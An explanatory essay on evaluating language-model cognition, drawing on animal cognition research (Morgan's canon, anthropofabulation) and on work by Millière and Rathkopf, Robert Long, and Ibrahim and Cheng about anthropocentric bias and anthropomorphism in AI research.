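The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that a mind's underlying architecture matters only through its effects on psychological and social properties. They count cognitive abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, as psychological properties, so on their view some differences in thinking could matter. But anyone who defends the first premise still has to explain why a particular difference is relevant. Some people add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and others add 36 and 60 and take one away, but nobody thinks either group matters less.

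### Measuring minds against an idealised human

So far, differing from humans has not turned out to be a fault in itself. But researchers easily slip into treating it as one, and those who study animals have had this problem much longer than those who study language models.

In the 1890s the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that scientists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The claim that next-word prediction is enough to explain a chatbot's answers follows the same pattern. The rule protects researchers from overestimating animals but not from underestimating them. To apply it, researchers must also be able to tell which explanation is the lower one. The philosopher Elliott Sober preferred to rely on evidence, writing that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

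Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the combined mistake of defining a mental ability by how humans perform it and exaggerating how well they do. Researchers who make this mistake compare animals with an ideal person who is never distracted and never relies on a rule of thumb. Critics make the same unfair comparison when they treat a language model's wrong answer to a trick question as proof that it can't reason, although people fall for trick questions too.

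Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two further biases. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is supposed to measure. People and animals often fail for other reasons, and so do models:

| Reason for failing | People and animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The test also demands something else | An animal recognises itself in a mirror but has no wish to remove the mark on its body | A model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", but chooses wrongly when asked which is better English |
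| Another process interferes | A bilingual child thinks of the word in the wrong language | Memorised sums get in the way of a general method of addition |
| There is too little room to work | A student can't do a problem mentally but can on paper | A model has to answer at once, without a chain of thought |

An experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues illustrates the last row. Before answering, it can refine its internal vectors as many times as the researchers allow, without writing anything. In one test question, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was "too big". The model favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few rounds and the right one, "glow sticks", after more. A researcher who tested it with only a few rounds might have concluded that it couldn't solve such problems.

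The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that if a model gets the right answers in a non-human way, its method can't be general and it isn't really competent. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if people add differently, whereas one with a giant table of memorised sums can't. Block's machine seems so empty because it too relies on stored answers rather than a general procedure.

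It is sometimes reasonable to be suspicious of a strange method. The network that learned taxi routes through Manhattan gave good directions until researchers closed a few streets. But they found this weakness by testing the network, and the same test would expose a taxi driver who had only memorised routes.

One objection is that human thought is the only sensible standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point, but they object to defining an ability by the way humans do it. If "reasoning" means something that neurons do, then computers can't reason by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

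### Accepting differences without exaggerating them

In *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, Robert Long describes two characters. The "Sneerer" points out that language models make things up and contradict themselves, and concludes that they can't be very intelligent. The "Defender" replies that people do these things too. Long agrees with the Defender that error doesn't rule out intelligence, but thinks both characters are wrong to treat likeness to humans as what matters.

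Long points out that language models did not evolve by natural selection and usually have no bodies. A developer can pause a model, restart it, or run many copies at once. Models also learn language first, whereas people can have experiences without words. These differences don't establish that models lack any particular human trait, but Long argues that they should affect how researchers interpret models' behavior.

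Errors are useful evidence for the same reason. A specific pattern of errors, such as the reversal curse, suggests that models store facts differently from people. This is more informative than the fact that both make mistakes, which is true of everything.

Long takes the lesson from research on animals, which progressed when scientists stopped asking only whether an animal acted like a human. That question had led them to overrate some animals' behaviour and underrate others'. An animal may fail a human test but be good at something the test doesn't cover, or pass it in an unexpected way.

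People who are open-minded about unfamiliar minds risk seeing thought where there is none. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe the tendency to attribute human traits to technology as automatic and unconscious, even among experts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more common.

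Looking inside a model doesn't completely protect researchers from this tendency. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern in a network that looks like a familiar step in human thinking but contributes little to what the network does. Researchers can reduce that risk by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's answers change, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

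Ibrahim and Cheng also argue that human-centred assumptions can hold research back, such as the assumptions that models have to reason in ordinary language and that researchers should evaluate them with tests made for people. The model that refined its vectors before answering is a counterexample to the first. So treating models as human can lead researchers to overlook abilities, as well as to imagine them.

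The comparison with animals is limited because a chatbot, unlike a chimpanzee, has learned from millions of pages in which people describe their reasoning. It can produce phrases like "wait, that can't be right" whether or not it has checked anything. Researchers should therefore be more cautious about what a chatbot says about its thinking than about a chimpanzee's behaviour, and rely more on testing it with new problems and on experiments inside the network.
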